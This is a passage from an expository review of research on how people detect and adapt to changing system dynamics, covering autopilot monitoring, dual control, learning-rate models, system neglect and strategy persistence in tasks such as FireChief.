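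Rouse's 1981 proposal, which Gawron also reports, explains more of the results. He suggested that controlling the system helps when it provides cues directly related to the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them. Wickens and Kessel later found that the kind of workload also matters. Mental arithmetic impaired detection by monitors, while a second tracking task impaired detection by controllers, presumably because it competed with the first for the same control of movement.

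Some failures are also much harder to notice than others. Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots monitoring an autopilot missed 39 of 216 failures in which it stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Without a warning light, the average delay was 15.7 seconds when the autopilot stopped working and 7.2 seconds when it steered off course. An autopilot that has stopped working may leave the aircraft on course for a while, so pilots have nothing to notice at first.

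The laboratory experiments may also overstate how well monitors detect changes in practice. Wickens and Kessel changed the dynamics about every 30 seconds, which gave monitors good reason to stay alert, whereas a real autopilot may work for months without a fault. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected fewer failures of an automatic system when it was more reliable.

### Steering a system and testing it

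Controllers can also move the stick just to see what happens, an advantage that Kessel and Wickens mention but did not test. How much they learn from this depends on the size of the movement.

Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every step of the one-equation system:

x(next) = x + b·u + noise

The operator can estimate the gain b by dividing the observed movement by the input u. This also divides the noise by u, so the estimate has a standard error, or typical inaccuracy, of 1/u. An input of 5 gives a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 2 from a gain of 1. An input of 0.5 gives a standard error of 2, which is too large to tell them apart. With n inputs of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2/√n, so it takes 100 steps to match the precision of one input of 5.

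A large test input makes a change easier to detect than the small corrections of good control do, but it also disturbs the system. If the system is on target, an input of 5 moves it about 5 units away when the gain is 1 and about 10 when the gain has doubled. Each input both steers the system and tests it, and the best input for steering is rarely the best for testing. The Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for this problem in the early 1960s.

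Uncertainty makes the conflict worse. Suppose the operator's best estimate of the gain is m, with variance v, and the operator wants the smallest expected squared error at the next step. That error is (x + m·u)² + v·u² plus a constant for the noise, and the input that minimises it is

u = −m·x / (m² + v)

With m = 1, the operator corrects the whole error when there is no uncertainty (v = 0) but only half of it when v = 1. An operator who looks only one step ahead therefore makes smaller inputs after a surprise, and these provide less information about what has changed. Planning further ahead can justify a larger input. The forceful correction that Weir and Phatak described may steer the vehicle and also help the operator learn how it now responds.

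Testing is not always worth the disturbance. If the gain doubles and the operator keeps applying −0.8x, the average squared error rises from 1.04 to 1.56. Applying a test input of 5 when the system is at the target would immediately add about 100 to the squared error, and the improved control would take about 190 steps to make up for it. If the gain triples, the old rule makes the error grow, but the growing corrections soon reveal the change without a test. A test is most useful for a change that does little harm now but could become dangerous later.

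Some changes stay hidden as long as the operator follows the same rule. Suppose the next error is a·x + b·u, where x is the current error and u is the operator's input. Before the change, a and b are both 1, so an input of −0.8x leaves an error of 0.2x. If a rises to 1.4, which makes the error grow when there is no input, and b rises to 1.5, the same input leaves 1.4x − 1.2x, which is again 0.2x. The errors and inputs are the same as before, so the operator can neither see nor feel a difference. Briefly letting go of the stick would reveal the change, because an error of 10 would grow to 14 instead of staying at 10.

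### Testing whether one's actions have any effect

In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme change of dynamics, in which people's actions stop having any effect. Ninety participants aged 8 to 25 chose between coloured planes that flew among three islands. With one pilot, the plane's colour determined its destination. The other pilot followed a fixed route whatever the participant chose. The pilots swapped eleven times, unannounced, over 360 choices. After every six choices, participants predicted where two of the planes would go and said which pilot was flying.

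Only one of the two planes on offer could help identify the pilot. From the lighthouse island, for example, the pink plane went to the palm tree island with either pilot, so its arrival there favoured neither. The green plane went to the volcano island with the pilot whose routes depended on colour, and to the palm tree island with the fixed-route pilot. In the easier parts of the task, planes followed the rule 90 per cent of the time and went to each of the other two islands 5 per cent of the time. Seeing the green plane arrive at the palm tree island therefore favoured the fixed-route pilot by 18 to 1. In the harder parts, where the rule held 80 per cent of the time, the ratio was 8 to 1.

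Participants who chose the informative plane more often were better at identifying the pilot, and this relationship strengthened with age. Accuracy rose clearly with age among the half who chose it most often (71 per cent of the time on average), but not reliably among the other half (40 per cent). These are correlations, and people who understood the rules better may have been better at both choosing the plane and naming the pilot. Understanding may matter because, in Raab and colleagues' simulations, always choosing the informative plane helped only a learner that already knew both pilots' rules, while learners that had to discover the rules from experience did better by choosing at random.

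Participants of all ages were more accurate when their choices mattered. Raab and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards believing in one's own control, and found that informative choices improved predictions more when control was absent. But the task leaves out the central difficulty of dual control. Participants earned treasure only for predictions, so making an informative choice did not reduce their reward, whereas a driver who turns the wheel sharply to check for ice may run off the road.

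### Acting on a changing environment or observing it

Controllers and monitors in the tracking experiments had different evidence. Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021) matched the evidence exactly in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*. Their 24 participants saw short sequences of cards from two decks, one mostly orange and one mostly blue. In the observation condition, the computer occasionally changed decks, and participants had to say which one it was using. In the action condition, participants pressed one of two keys to draw from a target deck, and the keys occasionally swapped decks.

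Participants were about 82 per cent accurate both when acting and when observing, but they changed their minds more slowly when acting. They needed contrary evidence of about 4.2 to 1 to abandon their previous answer when acting, compared with 2.8 to 1 when observing. Weiss and colleagues fitted a model that estimates how often a person believes the environment changes. The true rate was 0.125 per trial, or once in eight trials. Participants behaved as if it were 0.115 when acting and 0.191 when observing.

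In this model, the possibility of a change limits a person's confidence at the start of each trial. If h is the believed rate of change, the odds in favour of the old answer cannot exceed (1 − h)/h before new evidence arrives. This limit was 7.7 to 1 for acting and 4.2 to 1 for observing. The greater confidence when acting helped when changes were rare and hurt when they were frequent, so participants were more accurate when acting in the stable blocks and when observing in the volatile ones.

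Having to think ahead does not explain the difference. Weiss and colleagues asked another 25 people, who had no control over the cards, either to name the deck just used or to predict the next one. Responses to changes did not differ reliably between the two tasks. The researchers suggest that people who act may be testing whether their last choice was right, or may expect the effects of their own actions to change less often than events outside their control.

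These results are compatible with those of Wickens and Kessel, because controllers in that study could use their own inputs as extra evidence, an advantage that Weiss and colleagues deliberately removed. Acting can therefore give people more evidence of a change but make them require more evidence, and the balance between these effects may differ from task to task.

The studies also differed in what changed. Wickens and Kessel changed how a moving cursor responded to the stick, both when participants controlled it and when they monitored an autopilot. In the card task, the meaning of the participant's own keys changed in one condition and the computer's choice of deck changed in the other. No participant watched someone else press keys whose meaning had changed, which would have been the closest equivalent to monitoring an autopilot.

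## How do people tell a real change from noise?

People usually revise their expectations more when the evidence for a change is stronger, but they adjust too little for how noisy a system is and how often it changes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants predict the next position, number or colour in a series, and experimenters compare these predictions with those of an ideal learner.

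### Learning from prediction errors

Many models of learning use the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose a system's gain has just doubled from 1 to 2, but the operator still believes it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no noise, the estimate rises to 1.2, then 1.36, then 1.49, and correcting 90 per cent of the error takes eleven observations. With a learning rate of 0.8, it takes two.

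A high learning rate makes an estimate more sensitive to noise. Even when the true value is steady, the estimate keeps varying around it, with a variance α/(2 − α) times that of the noise, where α is the learning rate. This is one-ninth of the noise variance at a learning rate of 0.2 and two-thirds at 0.8. If the true value never changes, the best policy is to lower the learning rate with each observation, using 1/n for the nth, which gives a plain average. But the hundredth observation then moves the estimate by only 1 per cent of the error. If the system's gain doubles at that point, the learner's estimate will stay close to the old value for a long time.

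A constant learning rate gives more weight to recent experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* uses this version of the rule to model how people judge an automated aid. Each piece of advice is scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest piece of advice has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128.

### The best learning rate for drift

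Suppose the true value takes a random step with variance q before each observation, and noise with variance r affects the observation itself. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity, gives the learning rate with the smallest average squared error. Let P be the variance of the learner's estimate just before an observation. The best learning rate K is the share of the total uncertainty that comes from the estimate and not from the noise:

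K = P / (P + r)

The observation reduces the variance of the estimate to P·r/(P + r), and the next random step adds q. After many observations, the reduction and the increase balance:

P = P·r/(P + r) + q

which simplifies to P² = q(P + r), so

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With r = 4 and q = 1, P is 2.56 and the best learning rate is 2.56/6.56, or 0.39. With q = 4, P is 6.47 and the best learning rate is 0.62. The best learning rate depends only on the ratio of q to r, so doubling both variances leaves it unchanged.

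The table shows the average squared error of the estimate just before each observation, with r = 4 throughout.

| Learning rate | No drift | q = 1 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 5.47 | 21.3 |
| 0.39 | 0.97 | 2.56 | 7.34 |
| 0.62 | 1.80 | 2.97 | 6.47 |

A learning rate of 0.1 is the best of the three when the value doesn't change and by far the worst when it drifts quickly. Using too high a rate when the value drifts slowly does much less harm, so someone who is unsure whether q is 1 or 4 is better off choosing a rate near the upper end.

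### The probability of a sudden jump

When the dynamics drift gradually, learners should adjust their estimate by the same fraction of every error, large or small. This rule doesn't suit dynamics that change suddenly, because most errors are then pure noise and a few mean that the old estimate is useless.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a jump before each observation, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and after a jump all values over a range of 300 are equally likely. Suppose also that the learner knows the old value exactly. An error of 30 is three standard deviations, and the normal curve gives it a density of 0.000443 if nothing has changed. If a jump has occurred, the density is 1/300, or 0.00333, for any outcome in the range. Bayes' rule weights each density by how likely its explanation was beforehand:

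probability of a jump = (0.1 × 0.00333) / (0.1 × 0.00333 + 0.9 × 0.000443) = 0.46

*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a model that turns this probability into a learning rate:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω)·τ

Here Ω is the probability of a jump, and τ measures how uncertain the learner is about the current value. In the example τ is zero, so the learning rate equals the probability of a jump. When the learner is certain that a jump has just happened, they have only one observation of the new value, so τ is 1/2. It then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on as the learner averages more observations, until the next jump.

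| Error | Probability of a jump | Revision if the value jumps | Revision if the value drifts (rate 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 6.4% | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 46% | 14 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 97% | 39 | 15.6 |

A learner who expects jumps corrects very little of an error of 10 but almost all of an error of 40, while one who expects drift corrects the same fraction of both.

The right response to an error also depends on how noisy the system is and how often it jumps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the probability of a jump after an error of 30 falls from 46 to 5 per cent. If the noise stays the same but jumps occur only 1 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 7 per cent. This is a problem for any fixed detection limit, such as those researchers fitted to the tracking experiments. In the example, a jump becomes more likely than not when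 the error reaches 3.1 standard deviations if the chance of a jump is 10 per cent, 3.8 if it is 1 per cent and 4.3 if it is 0.1 per cent. A participant who expects frequent changes should therefore respond to smaller errors than a pilot who has not had a failure in years.

Calculating all this after every observation would be demanding, but a simpler method comes close. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) showed that combining several delta rules can approximate the ideal solution, and reported that a small number of them matched human predictions. Rules that update slowly do well while the value is steady, and rules that update quickly take over after a jump. The match with human behaviour is less certain than it first seemed, because a *Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) reported an error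 that changed some of the results.

### Responding differently to jumps and drift

In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt tested whether people treat the same error differently depending on how the world changes. Participants used a paddle on a ring to catch beams from a star. In one experiment, the average direction of the beams jumped to a new value about once in 16 trials. In the other, it drifted on every trial by a random step with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. Each experiment had 30 participants, who each completed 15 blocks of 100 trials. The instructions told them whether to expect sudden or gradual changes, but not how frequent or large the changes would be.

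The scatter of the beams also switched between a standard deviation of 10 degrees and one of 30. Participants could choose a small paddle, which earned 10 points for a catch, or one twice as wide, which earned 5. They lost 10 points for a miss with either paddle. The wide paddle was therefore the better choice when the beams were widely scattered, so a participant's choice of paddle showed how much noise they thought there was.

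The researchers calculated the learning rate on each trial by dividing the paddle's movement by the prediction error. Learning rates rose sharply with the size of the error when the direction jumped, but stayed fairly level for all but the smallest errors when it drifted. In the first experiment, a model designed for jumps fit all 30 participants better than one designed for drift, but in the second it did so for only three of the 30.

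People also distinguished a jump in direction from an increase in scatter, although both produce larger errors at first. They used the wide paddle more often for only about two observations after a jump, but for nearly ten after an increase in scatter.

When the beams were more scattered, participants moved the paddle less for an error of a given size, as they should. But scattered beams also produce more large errors, which can look like jumps and raise the learning rate. Foucault and colleagues think this could explain why Piray and Daw found that noise lowered learning rates while Pulcu and Browning found that it raised them. Unlike Piray and Daw, Pulcu and Browning did not tell participants that the value moved a little on every trial, so their participants may have mistaken large errors for jumps.

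Reviewers of the preprint had several doubts about its conclusions. One pointed out that participants often left the paddle where it was after a small error, which could make the learning rate appear to rise with the error. If someone corrects 60 per cent of the error whenever they move, but moves after only a fifth of the small errors and after all of the large ones, their average learning rate will be 0.12 for small errors and 0.6 for large ones, even though they never change how they learn. In the experiment with jumps, participants moved the paddle on only about 20 per cent of the trials with the smallest errors.

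Foucault and colleagues had already looked separately at the trials on which participants moved. On those trials, participants' corrections still grew more steeply with the error when the direction jumped than when it drifted, so reluctance to move probably does not explain the whole difference. The reviewer asked for a stricter test using a model with a fixed learning rate and the same reluctance to move. Other reviewers objected that the researchers had not fitted their models to individual participants, who might have mixed the two ways of learning, and that some claims lacked statistical tests. The researchers have promised to add these analyses.

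Participants were told which kind of change to expect, and nobody took part in both experiments. The results show that people can use this knowledge when they have it. The experiments did not test whether people can work out the kind of change for themselves, as a driver must when the brakes begin to respond differently and could be either failing suddenly or wearing down.

### Learning how fast to learn

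People may also learn from experience which learning rate suits a particular place. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, 50 participants fished for crabs at six locations around an island. On each visit, the crabs were scattered around a new central position. At two locations, the central position varied widely between visits but the crabs stayed close to it, so participants could learn almost everything from the first catch. At two others, the central position varied little and the crabs were widely scattered, so participants could learn little from the first catch. The remaining two were in between.

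The experiment separated the effect of experience with a location from the effect of the latest error. Participants always started in the middle of the screen, and the two sources of variation always had the same total variance. If that total is 100, the central position might contribute 80 and the noise 20, or the reverse. The first error is equally large on average in both cases, but the best initial learning rate under the Kalman filter is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Any difference in how people responded to the first catch therefore had to come from earlier visits.

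Learning rates fell during each visit, as they should when people become more certain of the crabs' position. Learning rates on the first response were also higher at locations with less noise. In the first experiment, this difference appeared only in the second half, but the change between halves was not statistically reliable. In a second experiment with 53 participants, initial learning rates again differed, this time between all three noise levels.

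People seem to adjust their learning rates quickly within a visit and slowly over many visits. In the first experiment, participants' adjustments went in the right direction but did not follow the best schedule. The model that fitted best raised or lowered its learning rate according to recent prediction errors, and started from a different rate at each type of location. The Kalman filter, which follows the best schedule, fitted worst, even worse than a delta rule whose learning rate never changed during a visit.

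### Attending to the signal and neglecting the system

People look much less capable in Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls, at first from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue ones. Massey and Wu varied how likely the switch was and how different the urns were, and displayed both throughout each trial.

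The chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each urn should strongly affect how people respond to a blue ball. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2 per cent and the urns contain 60 and 40 per cent red balls, the probability that a switch has occurred is 3 per cent. If the chance of a switch is 20 per cent and the urns contain 90 and 10 per cent red balls, the probability is 69 per cent.

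Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls (the signal) and too little to the facts about the urns (the system), a tendency they called system neglect. Someone who reacts to every blue ball in about the same way will underreact when the system is unstable and its signals are precise, and overreact when the system is stable and its signals are noisy. People could underreact in every condition and still show system neglect, as long as they underreacted most when the system was unstable and its signals were precise.

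In the first study, 40 participants saw 18 sequences of ten balls and estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. The sequences covered 12 combinations of switching probability and urn contents, and participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of them. In the most unstable and precise condition, a typical estimate rose by 11.6 percentage points when it should have risen by 23.1. In the most stable and noisy condition, it rose by 2.2 points when it should have risen by 5.6.

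The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the unstable condition, as Massey and Wu predicted. But participants made half of the ideal revision there and only about two-fifths in the stable condition, so these figures alone are weak evidence of system neglect. The model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the estimates is stronger evidence. Participants behaved as if a switching probability of 2 per cent were about 3 per cent and one of 20 per cent were about 10 per cent, so they treated a tenfold difference as about threefold.

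The second study addressed another objection, that random mistakes can look like underreaction when the correct answer is close to 100 per cent, because nobody can overshoot it by much. Massey and Wu gave 32 participants sequences from different systems for which the correct answer was nearly the same. For example, the chance of a switch is 41 per cent after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy system, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, precise one. The first sequence looks much more like a change, so people who neglect the system should judge a switch more likely after seeing it. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

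In the third study, 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an ideal learner, and changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have. An ideal learner predicts blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, participants first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was only 11 per cent on average. In the most unstable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90 per cent.

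The figure of 90 per cent overstates the underreaction. In that condition, a single blue ball can raise the probability from almost zero to about 70 per cent, so even an ideal learner would usually be well past 50 per cent when first predicting blue. Such jumps can't explain the 11 per cent figure, because participants were predicting blue when red was still clearly the better guess.

Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the estimation task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern (*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, 2026). Participants treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as if it were 3.7 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as if it were 6.5 per cent. They also treated the most informative balls as less than twice as strong evidence as the least informative, when they were really six times as strong. Another 30 people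 gave too little weight to this difference even when no switch was possible, so part of system neglect seems to be a general difficulty in judging how reliable evidence is.

System neglect also appears when values drift. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found that people forecasting a series of numbers overreacted to errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was relatively unstable. The overreaction hurt their forecasts more than the underreaction did. The experiment combined temporary shocks of size 10 or 40 with permanent shocks of size 0, 10 or 40 (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023, *Replication Report*). If these sizes are standard deviations, the formula for drift gives a best learning rate of zero without permanent shocks, 0.22 when the permanent shocks are 10 and the temporary ones 40, and 0.94 when the sizes are reversed.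 A forecaster who corrected about half of every error would overreact in the first two cases and underreact in the third.

### Why people look better in some tasks than in others

The beam and crab experiments seem to show people learning sensibly, while the urn experiments show a consistent bias. The results differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Foucault and colleagues looked mainly at how people responded to errors of different sizes within one kind of environment. The size of an error is part of the signal, so someone who attends only to the signal can still do well on that comparison. Massey and Wu compared responses to similar signals from different systems, where neglecting the system does the most harm.

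The beam task also gave much clearer signals than the urn task. Its jumps were always at least 90 degrees, which was three standard deviations even when the beams were most scattered. A blue ball from an urn that is 40 per cent blue is only weak evidence for or against a change.

Where the beam experiments measured how strongly people responded to the system, the results look rather like system neglect. In the experiment with jumps, participants used the wide paddle on 18 per cent of trials when there was little scatter and 49 per cent when there was a lot. The ideal model used it on 12 and 63 per cent. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but about three-fifths as much as the model.

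Participants also learned about the systems in different ways. In the urn task, they read two numbers that changed from trial to trial. In the crab task, they visited the same locations repeatedly and could learn from the results. Experience may therefore teach people what a displayed probability does not, but it does not reliably correct system neglect. In Massey and Wu's first study, system neglect weakened after the first few trials and then persisted. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) reports that people given more practice in 12 environments improved significantly in some and hardly at all in others.

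How strongly people react to change also depends on the kind of answer they give. People underreacted overall when they estimated probabilities and overreacted overall when they predicted colours. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give estimates stay too close to their previous number, while a choice between two colours allows no small adjustments. Operators make both kinds of response, such as turning a wheel a little further or switching procedures, so neither result shows how sensitive people are to change in general.

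### Prediction without control

Most of these tasks test prediction, and nothing the participant does affects the system. Participants can't turn the star by moving the paddle or change the urn by guessing blue. In some tasks, choices do affect what evidence people see. In the task from *Dynamic decision policy reconfiguration under outcome uncertainty*, by Bond, Dunovan and colleagues, people see the reward only for the option they choose, but the better option changes regardless of what they do.

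An operator's best learning rate also depends on the size of the inputs. In the previous section's example, the estimate of the gain had a noise variance of 0.04 when the input was 5, and a noise variance of 4 when the input was 0.5. If the gain drifts with a variance of 0.04 per step, the best learning rate is 0.62 for an operator who keeps using inputs of 5, and about 0.10 for one who keeps using inputs of 0.5.

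The operator should therefore update their estimate of the gain quickly after large inputs and slowly after small ones, even when the gain drifts at a constant speed. Someone who uses the same learning rate for both will mistake noise for a change after small inputs, or respond too slowly to a real change after large ones. Researchers cannot test whether people make this adjustment with a task in which participants only predict.

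## Why do people keep using a strategy after the rules have changed?

People often keep using a strategy that worked before, even after they notice that the system has changed. They do this partly because its past success makes it attractive and partly because they no longer see what the alternatives would bring. Keeping the old strategy can hurt their performance, but it is sometimes the right decision.

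### Fighting a simulated fire

FireChief, created by Omodei and Wearing, is one of the few microworlds that researchers have used to study changing conditions. The participant has 260 seconds to stop a fire from spreading across a map of forest, clearings and property, and scores higher the less of the map burns. Trucks and helicopters can both drop water, which takes 4 seconds. Trucks can also clear a fire-break, a strip that the fire cannot cross, in 2 seconds. Helicopters move three times as fast as trucks, but trucks carry twice as much water. The wind determines where the fire spreads next.

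In *Cognitive Modeling of Strategies in Dynamic Tasks*, De Obeso Orendain and Wood sorted 1,728 recorded trials by 72 people into four strategies. In the Barrier strategy, participants build a line or semicircle of fire-breaks to contain the fire. In Non-Barrier, they scatter fire-breaks across the map and drop water in between. Stop and Follow use only water. In Stop, participants concentrate it on the most intense fires, while in Follow they spread it out and don't target the strongest flames.

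In *Cognitive flexibility and adaptability to environmental changes in dynamic complex problem solving tasks*, Cañas, Quesada, Antolí and Fajardo (2003) studied how people cope when a task's conditions change. In *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies*, Cañas, Antolí and colleagues (2005) state the central claim of this research, which is that failing to adapt hurts performance only if the change is relevant to the person's current strategy.

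In FireChief, the effect of a rule change probably depends on the participant's strategy. A typical barrier has about 15 fire-breaks and takes 60 seconds to build. If each fire-break suddenly takes 4 seconds instead of 2, and the trucks work one after the other, the barrier takes 90 seconds and the fire may get past before it is finished. A participant who only drops water is unaffected and may never discover the change, but would be affected most if water drops became slower instead. A change of wind can leave a barrier on the wrong side of the fire, while someone who follows the flames with water is already moving with them.

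For a fair test, researchers have to establish which strategies depend on the changed condition before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could call any change that lowered scores relevant and any other change irrelevant, and no result could count against the claim.

Lower scores after a change are also not enough to show that people were inflexible. When the wind was strong and constant, trials with the Barrier strategy scored 81.6 on average and those with Non-Barrier scored 72.4. Suppose a change cuts the Barrier score to 60 and leaves the other alone. Someone who keeps building barriers loses 21.6 points, but even someone who switches immediately loses 9.2, because the next-best strategy was always worse. Only the remaining 12.4 points are lost by persisting. Conversely, a participant whose score doesn't fall may be just as inflexible but have been using a strategy that the change didn't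 affect. Researchers therefore need to record which strategies people use after a change as well as their scores.

Participants also choose their own strategies, so differences in scores between strategies partly reflect differences between the people using them. The Stop strategy had the highest average score, 92, but De Obeso Orendain and Wood attribute this to two participants who used it extremely well from the start. Less skilled participants tried it and quickly gave it up. Assigning strategies at random would separate the effect of the strategy from the skill of its user.

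### How past rewards keep a strategy in use

De Obeso Orendain and Wood built a computer model that plays FireChief. It uses ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought, in which a large set of if-then rules produces behaviour. Each rule has a utility, a number that represents how valuable the rule has been so far. When several rules could apply, the model uses the one with the highest utility, although a random component sometimes changes the order. Each reward adjusts the utilities of the rules that led to it, following the delta rule from the previous section with the reward in place of the observation.

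Suppose the old strategy has earned a reward of 10 so often that its utility is also 10. An alternative earns a reward of 6 and has a utility of 6. Then the rules change, and the old strategy earns only 2. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no random component, the utilities change as follows.

| Uses since the change | Utility of the old strategy | Utility of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
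| 1 | 8.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6 |

The alternative is better from the first trial after the change, but the learner uses the old strategy four more times, each time earning 4 points less than the alternative would. The learner persists longer after a milder change. If the old strategy still earns 5 points, the learner uses it eight more times, each time earning only 1 point less.

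Longer training has a limited effect on how long people keep using the old strategy. If the strategy's utility starts at zero, five rewards of 10 raise it to 6.7, and the learner gives it up after one bad result. Sixteen rewards raise it to 9.7, and the learner gives it up after three. But the utility can never exceed 10, so even after a thousand more successes, the learner would give it up after four. Under this rule, past rewards explain why people persist for a while, but not for very long.

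A learner can stay stuck for much longer if it has given the alternative a low utility. Suppose it tried the alternative early on, did badly and gave it a utility of 1. After the change, the old strategy's utility falls towards 2 and levels off there, which is still higher. The learner never finds out that the alternative would yield 6, because a strategy's utility changes only when the learner uses it. In ACT-R, the random component can end this, because it occasionally makes the model try a strategy with a lower utility.

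The choice of what to reward also matters. De Obeso Orendain and Wood first tried rewarding the model once at the end of each trial, then after each major step, such as finishing a barrier. Neither worked well, because hundreds of rules could fire between rewards and the rules responsible for a success often got no credit. The final version rewards each command that succeeds and penalises failed commands and wasted time. The final result of each trial also changes the utilities of the rules that select a strategy, but not those of other rules.

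Rewarding the model for each completed step could easily prolong a bad strategy. A truck that completes a fire-break earns the same reward whether or not the fire-break is still in the right place. After the wind changes, the model could keep collecting small rewards for work that no longer protects anything, and receive feedback on the mistake only when the trial ended. People who judge their progress by how smoothly each step goes could make the same error.

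Across 40 simulated participants, the model improved with practice much as people did. It used the Barrier strategy on 66 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent for people. It was less accurate about the rarer strategies, using Stop on 11 per cent of trials and Follow on 6 per cent, compared with 2 and 16 per cent for people. These results come from a scenario that did not change. *An account of cognitive flexibility and inflexibility for a complex dynamic task* used a later version of the model to simulate people whose previous training had made them more or less flexible, and explained the difference by how rewards had shaped their choice of strategy. De Obeso Orendain (2014) developed the same account at greater length in *Cognitive modelling of complex problem solving behaviour*.

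The simulations show that learning from rewards is enough to produce inflexibility, but not that it causes inflexibility in people. The original model also had all four strategies available from the start, so it always had an alternative when it persisted with one. A person may persist because they can't think of an alternative, and adjusting utilities would not help with that.

### An "unstable" system whose rules stay the same

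A person who understands how a system works can predict what a new action will do before trying it, so they don't have to rely on past rewards. *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment* (Osman and Speekenbrink, 2012) examined whether people acquire such knowledge only by controlling a system or also by predicting its outcomes. Some participants learned to control an outcome by setting cues, and others learned to predict it from changes in the cues.

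In the first study, with 60 participants, the predictors controlled the outcome as well as the controllers did after a short familiarisation period. In the second, with 28, the controllers knew as much about the system as the predictors but still had an overall advantage. *Prediction vs. Control* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found that learning by control brought only limited gains in later control. In one of its experiments, predictors were more accurate about how cues and outcome were related. Knowledge transferred between prediction and control more readily than in Kessel and Wickens's tracking experiment, in which monitoring a system did little to help people control it.

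Osman and Speekenbrink compared stable and unstable environments, which sounds like a comparison between fixed and changing rules. But "unstable" here probably means noisier. *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty* (2015) gives the equation for a closely related task, in which participants use three hormones to control the release of a neurotransmitter:

y(next) = y + b·x₁ − b·x₂ + noise

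The first hormone raises the release, the second lowers it and the third has no effect. The two conditions have the same gain b and differ only in the standard deviation of the noise, which is 16 in the condition the article calls stable and 32 in the other. If the 2012 study used "stable" in the same way, its results show how well people learn a noisy system, but not whether they abandon a strategy when the dynamics change.

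Noise gives people a reason to keep their strategy after a miss. With a standard deviation of 32, a participant who sets the hormones perfectly will still miss the target by more than 40 on about one trial in five. With a standard deviation of 16, this happens about once in 80 trials. A miss that large is therefore a fairly good reason to change strategy when the noise is low, but a poor one when it is high. The 47 participants in the 2015 study reported exploring less in the noisier condition, and did no worse in later tests of control.

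### An option that improves after people abandon it

Simple choice tasks make persistence easier to measure, because experimenters know which option is better on every trial. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose between two unlabelled buttons 100 times. The safe button always gave 250 points, and the risky one gave either 500 or nothing. The chance of getting 500 rose by one percentage point per trial in one condition, from 1 to 100 per cent, fell from 100 to 1 per cent in another, and stayed at 50 per cent in a third. Nobody told the participants about these changes. In the two changing conditions, the better button switched at trial 50.

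Some participants saw only the result of the button they pressed, while others also saw the result the other button would have given. The table shows how often participants chose the better button after trial 50.

| Risky button | Saw one result | Saw both results |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better | 44% | 52% |
| Getting worse | 67% | 64% |

*Choice adaptation to increasing and decreasing event probabilities* (Cheyette, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger gap in an experiment with 240 people who saw only one result. When the risky button was getting worse, participants were choosing it half the time at trial 50, exactly when they should have been switching away from it. When it was getting better, they didn't choose it half the time until trial 98. They chose the better button 83 per cent of the time in the first half and only 33 per cent in the second.

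People have trouble noticing when an option improves because they have usually stopped trying it. When the risky button starts with a 1 per cent chance of yielding points, someone who presses it on each of the first five trials has an 86 per cent chance of getting nothing. If they then stay with the safe button, they won't find out even if the risky one becomes a near-certain 500 points. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People do notice a decline, because they are still pressing the button as it gets worse. Cheyette and colleagues' participants switched between buttons on 21 per cent of trials when the risky one was improving, compared with 30 per cent when it was getting worse.

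This is only part of the explanation. Showing participants both results helped, but they still chose the better button 12 percentage points less often when the risky one was improving. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change has an effect of its own.

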